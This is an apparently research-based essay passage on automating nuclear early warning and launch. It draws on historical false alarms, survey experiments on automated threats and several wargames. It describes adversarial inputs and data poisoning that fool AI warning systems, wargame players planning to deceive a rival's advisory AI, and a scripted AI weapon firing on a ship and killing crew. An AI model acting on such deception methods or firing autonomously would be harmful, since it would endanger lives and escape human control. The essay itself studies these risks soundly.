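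The record of alarms without a launch is not much help in estimating how often human checks fail. Suppose two states each had two serious alarms a year for 40 years, or 160 in total, and never launched. If the chance of a false launch were 1.9% per alarm, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no launches. The record is therefore too short to distinguish a failure rate of one in 10,000 alarms from one in 100. Estimates of that rate depend heavily on judgment, and so does any comparison of human and automated checks.

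### When one side's alert sets off the other's alarm

So far, the model treats the two sides' alarms as independent. But a state may respond to a false alarm by preparing its forces, and its rival's sensors may detect the preparations. After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether this could start a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed official gave no assurance that it couldn't and hoped the Soviet system was as secure as the American one. The Soviet training launch of March 1980 showed that one side's routine activity could cause a serious alarm on the other side.

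Suppose two rival forces would each have two serious alarms a year if neither reacted to the other. An automated force raises its readiness after every serious alarm, and a human-run force does so after one in four. Half of these increases in readiness cause a serious alarm on the other side, which may lead to further increases. If only one side is automated, the human-run side has 3.2 alarms a year and the automated side has 2.4. If both sides automate, each has four.

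| Invented case: expected false launches a year | Both-human pair | Mixed pair | Both-automated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent alarms | 0.0004 | 0.0022 | 0.0040 |
| One side's alert can cause the other's alarm | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.0080 |
| Independent alarms, but people facing a machine miss 1 in 500 | 0.0004 | 0.0060 | 0.0040 |

Chain reactions double the risk for the pair in which both sides are automated but raise it by only about a quarter for the mixed pair, because people let most alarms pass without raising readiness. The mixed pair's advantage would shrink if people were more easily alarmed. They may raise readiness more often than the one in four alarms assumed here, since the US Strategic Air Command did so on both 3 June and 6 June 1980 with people in charge.

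A chain reaction is less likely to start if a government can explain an alert to its rival, but the exchange after the 1979 false alarm went badly. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that "there should be no errors in such matters". The United States replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable". A senior State Department adviser thought the reply insulting, and the Soviet government called it unsatisfactory.

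### Would a machine filter alarms better?

The invented rates are based on the assumption that machines are worse than people at catching false alarms, but some of the checks in 1979 and 1980 would have been easy to automate. A program could have compared SAC's screen with the sensor data in well under a second. NORAD automated part of this task after June 1980. It added software that checked whether an outgoing message matched the original data, and a monitor that alerted its staff whenever the system sent a real attack warning. Before then, NORAD could not see what the other command posts were receiving.

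People also followed procedures when judgment would have served them better. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any sign of attack, and did so again on 6 June even though NORAD already knew its system could produce false warnings. SAC later told its duty officers to compare the two sources of data first under most conditions. Human checks prevented irreversible actions but not unnecessary alerts.

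The mistaken Soviet order of the 1970s gives a rough measure of the same weakness. It went to about 30 command centres and one missile division obeyed it, a failure rate of about 1 in 30, which is far above 1 in 10,000. But Podvig now describes it as an order to raise readiness, distinct from the preliminary command, so obeying it was a reversible step. Officers would presumably have been more careful with an order to launch.

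The case for human checks is strongest when an error is new or depends on context. Petrov's crew found nothing wrong with the equipment or the software. Podvig writes that a later investigation reportedly blamed the software, which had processed the satellite's signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. Petrov doubted the alarm because five missiles made no sense as a surprise attack. Designers could program a system to doubt alarms that show so few missiles, but they would have to think of that rule in advance, and a rival that discovered it could begin its attack with five missiles.

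### How people behave when a machine advises them

Most proposals for AI in early warning keep a person in the loop, so how well the filter works depends on how people treat the machine's advice. Horowitz describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which some participants had a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid for a monitoring task. Participants without the aid performed better. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice when other indicators, which were always correct, contradicted it.

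The American Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 made a similar mistake. Army researchers found that the whole Patriot community had a culture of "trusting the system without question", and that operators had in effect handed control to the machine. The Army has since trained crews on such scenarios.

Officers in 1979 and 1980 did not trust their screens in this way, probably because they also had data directly from the sensors. Podvig asks what would have happened if the officers had seen an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of a number. A call to NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion. Giving officers separate evidence that could contradict a machine may matter more than explaining the machine's reasoning.

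Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew little about AI and had little experience with it tended to be overconfident in it and were more prone to automation bias. This suggests that training warning officers could make human checks more reliable. But familiarity with AI in general is different from experience with a particular warning system, and officers rarely see how such a system behaves in a nuclear crisis.

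### Scarce data and deliberate deception

Nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train machine-learning systems on simulations. A program trained this way might have rated the 1979 display as very likely to be a real attack, since the display showed a simulated one. People rejected it because it did not match the live sensor data.

There is plenty of data on harmless events. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences in 18 months, and Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that Russia had collected more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena that affect its satellites. AI could learn to recognise sunlight, fires and known rocket launches very well, and so reduce false alarms. It would be much harder to test whether the same program would recognise a new kind of attack. A government that feared missing an attack, as Chinese officials reportedly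 do, might make the program more sensitive, which would bring back some of the false alarms.

Someone could also try to deceive the software. Horowitz and colleagues explain that specially designed inputs can make neural networks misidentify data with high confidence, and that tampering with training data can teach a system the wrong thing. A third party could use such methods to start a war between two others. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater worried instead that an attacker could send false data before a real strike, so that officers would still be looking for the error when the missiles arrived.

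### Does faster detection help?

The best case for automating warning is Horowitz's argument that faster detection gives leaders more time, though this depends on which part of the process is slow. On 3 June 1980, NORAD gave its first all-clear within three minutes, but the alarm continued for another 29 minutes. Faster detection would not have shortened that delay, but software that compared the two sets of data for SAC might have stopped the bomber crews from starting their engines.

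Some delays are physical, and software cannot shorten them. Satellites can detect a land-based missile shortly after launch, but the radars that provide the second check cannot see it until several minutes later. A faster satellite warning helps leaders only if they use the extra time to wait for the radars. If they act before the radars can confirm the warning, they lose the check that changed the result most in the Bayes calculation.

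The benefit also depends on which state gets the faster warning. If the slower rival automates detection but leaves the launch decision to people, it recovers some of the checking time whose loss made the mixed pair dangerous in the last row of the table. This would narrow the gap between the two states in warning speed but not in launch automation.

### Rivals at different stages of trust

Horowitz expects people's trust in a military technology to pass through three stages. Early enthusiasm makes them trust it more than it deserves, and automation bias is most likely at this stage. Disappointment or accidents then create a trust gap, in which they trust it too little even though it has improved. With experience, they reach calibration, where their expectations match what the technology can do. He presents this as a conceptual model, and individuals or organisations may move through it differently.

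Forecasting experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, which Horowitz and colleagues cite, support the second stage. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing each make mistakes. This distrust can be useful in early warning. Petrov's system had entered service nine months before the 1983 alarm, and Podvig thinks its poor reputation helped officers dismiss false alarms. Horowitz likewise suggests that a small trust gap could guard against automation bias.

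A more reliable system could be more dangerous for a time if officers trust it too much. Suppose an old system produces ten false alarms a year, and sceptical officers launch in response to 1 in 10,000 of them. The expected number of false launches is 0.001 a year. If a new system produces only one false alarm a year, but trusting officers launch in response to 1 in 500, the expected number doubles to 0.002 a year.

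Two rivals may reach each stage at different times, so one might trust its new system too much while the other still distrusts a similar one. Suppose each state is overconfident for ten years, with the failure and alert rates of an automated force in the chain-reaction row of the table, and performs as well as a human-run force the rest of the time. If both are overconfident during the same decade, the expected number of false launches over 20 years is about 0.085. If one is overconfident in the first decade and the other in the second, it is about 0.054. An automation gap reduces the risk in this case because at any time one side does not react to every alert by the other.

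The result assumes that both states eventually learn how much to trust their systems. They may not, because officers have false alarms to learn from but no real attacks. Podvig notes that secrecy within nuclear organisations also limits what they can learn from accidents. The GAO found in 1985 that false events in the American system had continued even though NORAD had fixed known faults. A state that automates later could avoid some of its rival's mistakes if it knew about them, but both governments have reasons to keep their worst alarms secret.

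## Can one side gain by automating its nuclear threats?

A government might deliberately give up control of its nuclear weapons to a machine. Its rival may back down if it believes the machine will fire in response to a certain action. A government could therefore want to automate more than its rival, even though this gap raises the risk of war for both sides.

### Giving up control on purpose

The usual model for this is the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Each would rather lose than crash, so neither can easily convince the other that they will keep going straight. A driver can solve this problem by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver must then swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels, they crash.

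Nuclear threats are hard to believe for a similar reason. A state that uses nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed rival can expect devastating retaliation, so the rival may assume that the threat is a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that automation can remove more of this doubt than other methods. If a leader makes a public threat or delegates authority to officers, a person still has to choose to fire. A computer doesn't take the consequences of firing into account unless someone has programmed it to.

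A threat can also work without being certain. Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state creates a risk of war that it cannot fully control. In one example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who then drives dangerously fast until the hitchhiker throws the gun away. The driver never has to choose to crash, so the threat is believable. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) calls this "a deliberate and controlled loss of control".

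Their example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the US Navy blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles. The navy let a tanker pass without boarding it and inspected a freighter only briefly. A machine programmed to stop every ship would not have shown this restraint. But the restraint seems to have encouraged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to ask for better terms. Human discretion helped keep the crisis under control but made the American threat less convincing.

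### How much risk is enough?

Suppose that the target loses 1 by yielding and each side loses 100 in a nuclear war. If the target crosses the line, there is a 5% chance that the threatener's machine will launch. The target's expected loss from defiance is then 5% × 100 = 5, which is more than it loses by yielding, so it should yield. Any chance of launch above 1% would be enough to make yielding the better choice.

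The threatener gains 1 if the target yields, but its machine might launch by mistake anyway. If the chance of such an accident is a, the threatener's expected gain is:

(1 − a) × 1 − a × 100

The expected gain is positive only if a is below 1/101, or just under 1%. The risk of an accident grows the longer the machine is on. At 0.1% a day, the expected gain is gone after ten days, so a target can remove that gain by stalling.

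Making a threat more certain can leave the threatener worse off. Suppose the threatener gains 1 if the target complies and loses 100 if there is a launch, and there is a 10% chance that the target will defy the threat. Leaving accidents aside, a 5% chance of launch after defiance gives the threatener an expected result of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If the machine is certain to launch, the result is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. Schelling preferred moderate risks for this reason, and gave the example of a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. He also compared such threats to a watchdog. A dog that is readier to bite intruders may also bite innocent passers-by more often. More sensitive sensors could likewise make a machine more likely to launch by mistake.

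Leaders may misjudge these risks because of two biases that James Johnson describes in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023). They tend to overestimate their control over events, so a leader making a threat might automate it even when the chance of an accident is well above 1%. They also tend to see their rivals as more disciplined and centralised than those rivals really are, so a leader facing a threat might not take the risk seriously enough to yield. Johnson concludes that the dangers outweigh any likely bargaining gain.

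### What if both sides automate?

Suppose two states want to control the same strait, and each can program a machine to respond if the other's ships enter. Each machine has a 5% chance of launching nuclear weapons if the rival's ships enter and a 0.5% chance of launching them by mistake during the crisis if the ships stay out.

| Invented case | Chance of war | First state's expected result | Second state's expected result |
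|---|---|---|---|
| Both-human pair, the two compromise | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed pair, the human side yields | 0.5% | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Both-automated pair, both send ships | 9.75% | −9.75 | −9.75 |
| Both-automated pair, each machine protects only home territory | 1% | −1 | −1 |

The first state gains by automating its threats if the second does not. Once the first has automated, the second's best option is to yield. It would lose 5 on average by defying the machine, and 9.75 by automating too and sending ships. Each state therefore wants to commit first, which could cause a race at the start of a crisis even if both have secure submarines and neither would gain from a first strike. The worst outcome is most likely if each commits before learning that the other has done the same.

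Equal automation is much less dangerous in the last row because the two red lines do not conflict. The states can avoid war without either backing down, so the only risk is an accident. The zero in the first row is too optimistic, since human leaders can also create risks by putting their forces on alert. Even so, the example gives a reason to expect that when two states make incompatible demands, war is more likely if both have automated their threats than if only one has.

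### Would the rival believe it?

The commitment works only if the rival sees it, believes it, thinks it hard to reverse, and has not already made one of its own. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) cites the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but does not tell the United States, so the machine deters nobody. The real Soviet Union also kept its Perimeter system secret, which suggests that it cared more about being able to retaliate than about winning concessions.

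Making a rival aware of an automated launch system is easier than making the rival believe it is switched on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state would not share its launch program's source code, because the rival might find a weakness. States also have a reason to bluff. In the example, a government that only pretends to switch on its machine can gain 1 without risking an accidental launch, and its rival knows this.

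A government could test the system in view of its rival, or stake its reputation on a public announcement. The rival might also learn the truth from spies or intercepted messages. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more believable from a government that is losing a war or is known to distrust its own army. But the rival does not have to be certain. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is on and a 50% chance that an active system would launch, it faces the same 5% risk as before.

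The commitment needs to be hard to reverse, because otherwise the rival may wait for leaders to switch the machine off. But if leaders cannot switch it off, they have no way to stop a launch when a sensor fails or when the rival backs down a little late. A rival can also look for actions that the program does not cover, such as sending ground troops against a machine that responds only to missiles and aircraft.

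### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested automated threats on two samples of the British public and one of Members of Parliament (MPs). Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to help defend it. President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. The researchers compared three versions of his threat:

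- An ambiguous threat does not mention using nuclear weapons.
- An explicit threat promises at least one nuclear strike on targets in Britain and other European countries, with Putin in control.
- An automated threat promises the same strike, but an AI system will launch it if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

In the last two versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

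The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants. They all read the ambiguous threat first, and then each read one of the two specific nuclear threats, with about half reading each. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the results for the ambiguous threat. After reading the ambiguous threat, 35% of participants thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After reading a specific nuclear threat, 56% thought so, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%.

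Participants who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the threat with Putin in control. They also put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake, even if NATO stayed behind the line, more than 13 points higher. In the automated-threat group, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% in the other group.

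The second study, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. The researchers removed the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the effect. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 MPs using the revised wording. Each MP read both the explicit and the automated threat, in random order.

| Effect of automating an explicit threat | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
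|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear change |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | No clear change | 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of accidental use | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear change |

The added effect of automation was inconsistent. The public found automated threats more believable in both studies, but was clearly less willing to cross the line in only one. MPs were less willing to cross it when the threat was automated, although they thought nuclear use about equally likely, at roughly 39%, whether or not it was. The public, but not MPs, expected more accidents from an automated system.

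It is puzzling that MPs backed down without finding the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The result could also be due to chance, since nine points is only about ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. Luck alone would produce a result this strong about 2% of the time, but the researchers tested three outcomes. If these were independent and automation affected none of them, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 6%. Automation moved MPs by only 0.18 on a seven-point scale, less than half the 0.39 that came from replacing an ambiguous threat with an explicit one.

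Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that fear of an accident could encourage a target to give in. That fear is a reason to give in only if doing so ends the danger. If Russia left the system on afterwards, NATO would face the same risk of an accident whether or not it had given in.

### Would leaders react in the same way?

The experiments are better evidence about how people respond to a threat they believe than about whether a state could make them believe it. Participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's claim, so they did not have to judge whether he was bluffing. A prime minister would probably receive less certain intelligence, and could consult allies, make a counter-offer or look for a response that would not trigger the machine. But in the first study, explicit threats also reduced support for military action that the threats did not cover, so such a response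 might still lack public support.

Two findings give some reason to take the surveys seriously. A review of 162 paired experiments, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found that political elites and the public reacted in the same direction more than 98% of the time. Members of the Israeli parliament were also more willing to use force when the public supported it, so public fear could influence a government that did not share it. But most MPs will never make a decision about nuclear war, and in this case their answers differed from the public's on two of the three outcomes.

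Leaders have resisted nuclear threats when the stakes were high. In 1999, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back. Neither state had automated its threat, so the case cannot show whether automation would have helped Pakistan.

We can also learn little from the surveys about leaders who might make such a threat. Such leaders would have to accept the risk of an accident and give up personal control, which no participant had to do. To show resolve, players in a RAND wargame did change how much autonomy their machines had, but they were not risking real lives. No version of the survey scenario included an automated British response, so the experiments compare a pair of human-controlled rivals with a pair in which only one is automated. They cannot test the prediction that two automated rivals would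 collide.

### An American "dead hand"?

The best-known proposal to automate American nuclear launch had a defensive purpose. In *America Needs a Dead Hand*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving presidents too little time to respond to an attack. During the Cold War, a land-based missile took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a submarine-launched missile took about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might take six. Lowther and McGiffin feared an enemy might hope to destroy American command links before the president could order retaliation.

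In their proposed system, the president would choose responses to different kinds of attack in advance. AI would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the launch. Unlike Perimeter, it would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, so it would not have to wait for nuclear explosions.

Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives: making forces better able to survive a first strike, striking first when intelligence indicated that an attack was coming, and placing missiles near rivals' borders to push them into arms control talks. They acknowledged that AI often fails and that it could not learn nuclear war by repeated practice, the way a program can learn the board game Go.

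O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that new Russian weapons had not changed the nuclear balance. Over a long distance, Russia's Avangard hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, which gives leaders more time. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but one that has existed for decades. O'Brien also doubted that AI could cope when an enemy feeds it false data or destroys the sensors and communications it depends on, whereas a Go program always has complete information about the board.

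Critics also argue that the United States has safer ways to guarantee retaliation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) recommend that it strengthen its second-strike forces and explicitly reject dead-hand systems. O'Brien suggests more mobile command posts, or a "letter of last resort" aboard each missile submarine. British submarines carry such letters, which contain the prime minister's instructions in case an attack destroys the government.

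Automation can add little to deterrence if American retaliation is already almost certain. If the chance of retaliation has fallen a long way, as Lowther and McGiffin feared it might, the case for automation is stronger, but so is the case for better submarines and command links.

A system that guards against surprise attack must always be on, so the risk of an accident also lasts longer than with a threat made during a crisis. If the chance of a false launch were 1 in 100,000 a day, the United States could expect one about every 270 years. The same system would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false launch during a ten-day crisis.

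Lowther replied to critics in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that AI had been only one of four options and that people make mistakes too. Lowther added that the United States had avoided nuclear disasters through layers of safeguards and that an AI system would need the same. That is a fair standard for comparing machines with people, but waiting for a second type of sensor or a human check would use up some of the minutes the system was meant to save.

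## What have wargames with human players found?

In a wargame, people play rival governments or commanders and decide what to do as a crisis develops. Players usually have more options than the participants in the Estonia surveys had, and they argue over them with colleagues. In some games they face opponents who respond to their moves. No published game appears to directly compare equally automated rivals with unequally automated ones, but several vary a related factor, such as who has a crew at risk, who holds a cyber advantage, or how much players know about the rival's AI.

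### RAND's crisis in East Asia

In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe a game set in a future East Asia that China dominates. The United States, Japan and South Korea try to counterbalance China, and every side has AI and autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, summarised the main moves in a 2020 article:

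1. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. It had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China simply watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
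4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. They then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at both fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

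The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalls that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and made it a different game.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but the moves in this summary suggest that misunderstanding mattered at least as much. The Americans did not understand the blockade, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. Machine speed is also hard to reproduce in a game that people play in turns, because the organisers have to decide what the fast systems would have done.

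Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, a milder version of the automated threats that Schwartz and Horowitz studied. The signal had no visible effect at step 2. China may have had little reason to react, since an automatic missile defence endangers a rival only if it attacks.

### Who decides, and who is at risk?

RAND considers separately whether people or machines make the decisions and whether people or machines are mainly present on the battlefield. It judges escalation less likely when people decide and machines fight, because people can intervene and losing a machine gives less reason to retaliate. It judges escalation extremely likely when machines decide and people are exposed. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation places the United States and Japan near the first combination and China near the second, and attributes the escalation in the game to this difference.

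This is the closest RAND comes to describing an automation gap, but it is RAND's reasoning about the game rather than a result of it. RAND lists the effect of different mixes of people and machines among the implications for deterrence, separately from the wargame's insights. There was no comparison game in which both sides had the same mix. By RAND's reasoning, China's combination would be dangerous against any rival, so the danger may have come from China's choices rather than from the difference between the two sides.

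The safer combination also had a drawback for Japan and the United States, which kept people in charge of decisions but let China determine when the conflict escalated. A government that wanted to avoid this might automate more of its own decisions, even if that made a crisis more dangerous.

The claim that states react less strongly to losing machines has better evidence. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran several games in which national security professionals responded to the shootdown of an American military aircraft. Some teams lost a drone and others lost a crewed aircraft, but the games were otherwise identical. According to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report on a talk about the research, no team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate.

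Lin-Greenberg expects this difference because leaders who lose a drone feel less need to weaken the rival or protect their reputation, and because they are less angry. Two real incidents fit the pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

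In RAND's game, however, Japan and the United States killed the crew of a Chinese submarine after losing only uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ship. They were responding to a series of attacks rather than a single shootdown, and they may have lacked a proportionate target because the submarine had people on board.

The loop model from the discussion of flash wars shows why that could matter. Suppose a side replies 1.2 times as severely after losing people, but only half as severely after losing machines. If both forces have crews, each round multiplies an incident's severity by 1.44. If only one does, the multiplier is 0.6 and the incident dies out. But if the uncrewed side can reply only by attacking people, its reply may be as severe as a crewed force's. The multiplier would then return to 1.44, and using drones would no longer limit escalation.

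*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg 2025), the book that came out of this research, argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Suppose two states have one incident a year, with a 10% chance that it leads to war. If drones triple the number of incidents but cut that chance to 2%, the expected number of wars falls from 0.10 to 0.06 a year. With six times as many incidents and the same 2% chance, it rises to 0.12.

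Lin-Greenberg's games concern a difference in who is at risk, which can exist even when both sides automate decisions to the same degree. People fly the drones in these games by remote control, so people still make the decisions on both sides.

### When players don't know how much AI the rival has

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran wargames to test the effect of information about a rival's AI. The games, described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2024), had 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They advised Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and second-strike capability.

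The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. They told one group that Purple's AI capabilities were roughly equal to Green's. The other group knew that Purple had AI, but not how much or how Purple used it. Both groups otherwise had the same information, and Purple escalated in every round whatever the players did.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, which CSIS had graded from 1 (least escalatory) to 6. Overall, the two groups' strategies and levels of escalation did not differ significantly. But the informed group chose the mildest responses 10 times, compared with 4 times for the uninformed group. The uninformed group chose level 3 responses more often, 23 times (60%) compared with 14 (36%). Informed players expected Purple's systems to detect weak signals, while uninformed players used stronger ones to test how Purple would react.

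By the third round, Purple had struck Green's airfields, early-warning radars and intelligence satellites with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones. The two groups still did not differ significantly in how likely they thought their own response was to lead to nuclear escalation. But the uninformed group chose significantly stronger conventional strikes. Its players hoped a decisive blow would make up for their lack of intelligence and end the fighting. Informed players preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

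This difference might be a chance result. It was the only significant one among the six main statistical comparisons CSIS reports. If the comparisons were independent and the information had no effect, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. The players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have influenced many of the answers. Because Purple's moves were fixed, the game cannot show whether the stronger strikes would have made the war worse.

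CSIS argues that its results run contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. However, the game could not test that view, because both groups faced a rival with AI. It also did not test the effect of an automation gap, because it varied only what players knew about the rival's AI, and neither group learned that Purple was more or less automated than Green. CSIS recommends further games in which the rival has no AI, or more of it.

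The effect of uncertainty may depend on whether fighting has begun. In the laboratory game by Abbink and colleagues, players attacked less often when they could not see each other's weapons. Those players were at peace and could leave each other alone, but CSIS's players had to respond to an attack.

### Can people and machines read each other's signals?

In RAND's game, people failed to understand the blockade, which a machine had recommended. Machines may also misread people, and RAND expects them to be worse than humans at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

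Players in the CSIS games wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, but worried that Purple's automated warning system might not be able to tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. They sent the sensors anyway because they needed the information and hoped that diplomats could explain the move.

CSIS argues that a program trained on past data should seldom classify extra surveillance flights as a sign of war, because such flights are common and wars are rare. As with early warning, this is less reassuring if a government that already fears an attack has set the program to treat one as likely.

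The players' plans could have made the problem worse. Some who knew about Purple's AI discussed slowing the crisis by deceiving the software that advised Purple's leaders. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI relying on old data and giving worse advice. CSIS also warns against blinding a rival that has a dead-hand system. Attacking an automated rival's command network may therefore weaken its forces but also make their behaviour harder to predict.

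Similar misunderstandings could arise at sea. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the retired submarine commander Tom Shugart considers encounters between crewed and uncrewed craft at least as likely as encounters between two uncrewed ones. The stakes may be higher when one craft is crewed, because people could die.

Shugart worked with Stanford University's Hoover Institution to organise a wargame set six years in the future. In the scenario, the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines against China in the South China Sea, and both powers deployed large uncrewed fleets. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the players concluded the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused to follow them. Shugart argues that the United States would give up little, because it would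 probably program its craft to behave that way anyway.

Since both sides had uncrewed fleets, the game provides little evidence about unequal automation. But if the players were right, restraint by one side can reduce the risk of accidents without an agreement.

### Unequal cyber advantages

The best evidence about an imbalance between nuclear rivals comes from a game about cyberattacks. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran it with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose rival had comparable forces. The organisers randomly gave each team one of four combinations:

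- an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for a time;
- a vulnerability that let the rival do the same to them;
- both; or
- neither.

The teams then planned responses to two scenarios. In the first, the rival took over a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of teams with only an exploit used them, compared with 11% of teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability and none of the teams without an exploit. Players who had only a vulnerability often said it made them more cautious, and some doubted that their own weapons would work. In this game, the opportunity to disarm the rival led to more nuclear use than the fear of being disarmed. This fits the earlier threshold calculation, in which automation lowered the faster side's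 threshold for striking by more than the slower side's.

These percentages describe single states, but either of two rivals can start a war, so they don't show that inequality doubles the danger. In an equal pair with exploits on both sides, either state might strike. The table combines single-team results into hypothetical pairs, assuming that the two states decide independently.

| Hypothetical pair | At least one state puts nuclear forces on alert (first scenario) | At least one state uses nuclear weapons (second scenario) |
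|---|---|---|
| Neither has an exploit | 48% | 0% |
| Only one has an exploit | 58% | 21% |
| Both have exploits | 62% | 21% |

On these figures, nuclear use is clearly more likely when one state has an exploit than when neither does, but no more likely than when both do. The risk in the unequal pair is well above the midpoint between the risks in the two equal pairs, so the imbalance may add some risk. But the state without an exploit would not make nuclear use less likely by acquiring one.

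There were too few teams to settle the matter. If the four groups were about the same size, 21% was about six teams and 11% about three. The teams also did not play against each other, so the table doesn't show how one state would react to the other's moves. An exploit that can disable a rival's nuclear forces is also a much greater advantage than somewhat faster decisions, and Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more effective than a real cyber weapon is likely to be.

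Players seem to have been overconfident in their cyber weapons. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability used nearly identical language about uncertainty, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams that had no exploit included one in their plans anyway. States might overestimate an advantage in automation in the same way, which would make the leading side more willing to attack than its real capabilities justify.

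### When do players hand over control?

Many of the vulnerable teams responded by pre-delegating or automating nuclear launch. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and planned to tell its rival that it had done so. Those commanders might mistake a computer fault for an attack on the command system.

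These decisions support the claim that the weaker side will compensate by giving up some control, which is one step in the argument that a gap in speed is dangerous. But the teams were worried about losing the ability to launch, not about deciding too slowly.

Players in a later Hoover game were more reluctant. The journalist Joshua Keating, who took part in autumn 2025, describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). His group played Chinese military leaders in a standoff with the United States over Taiwan. A naval commander asked for permission to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region and fire at threats. The system had been 95% accurate in tests. All the groups kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

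The organisers scripted a malfunction in which the system fired on an American ship and killed some of its crew, even though a human was in the loop. Because the malfunction was scripted, it does not show how likely such a failure is.

In one game, automating launch gave the vulnerable teams a way to preserve their nuclear deterrent, while in the other, the naval system would save a few seconds in defending ships. Michael Horowitz's hypothesis that states accept riskier automation when they doubt their ability to retaliate would explain the different results. But the games also had different scenarios and players, and neither was designed to test the hypothesis.

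### An AI council against a human one

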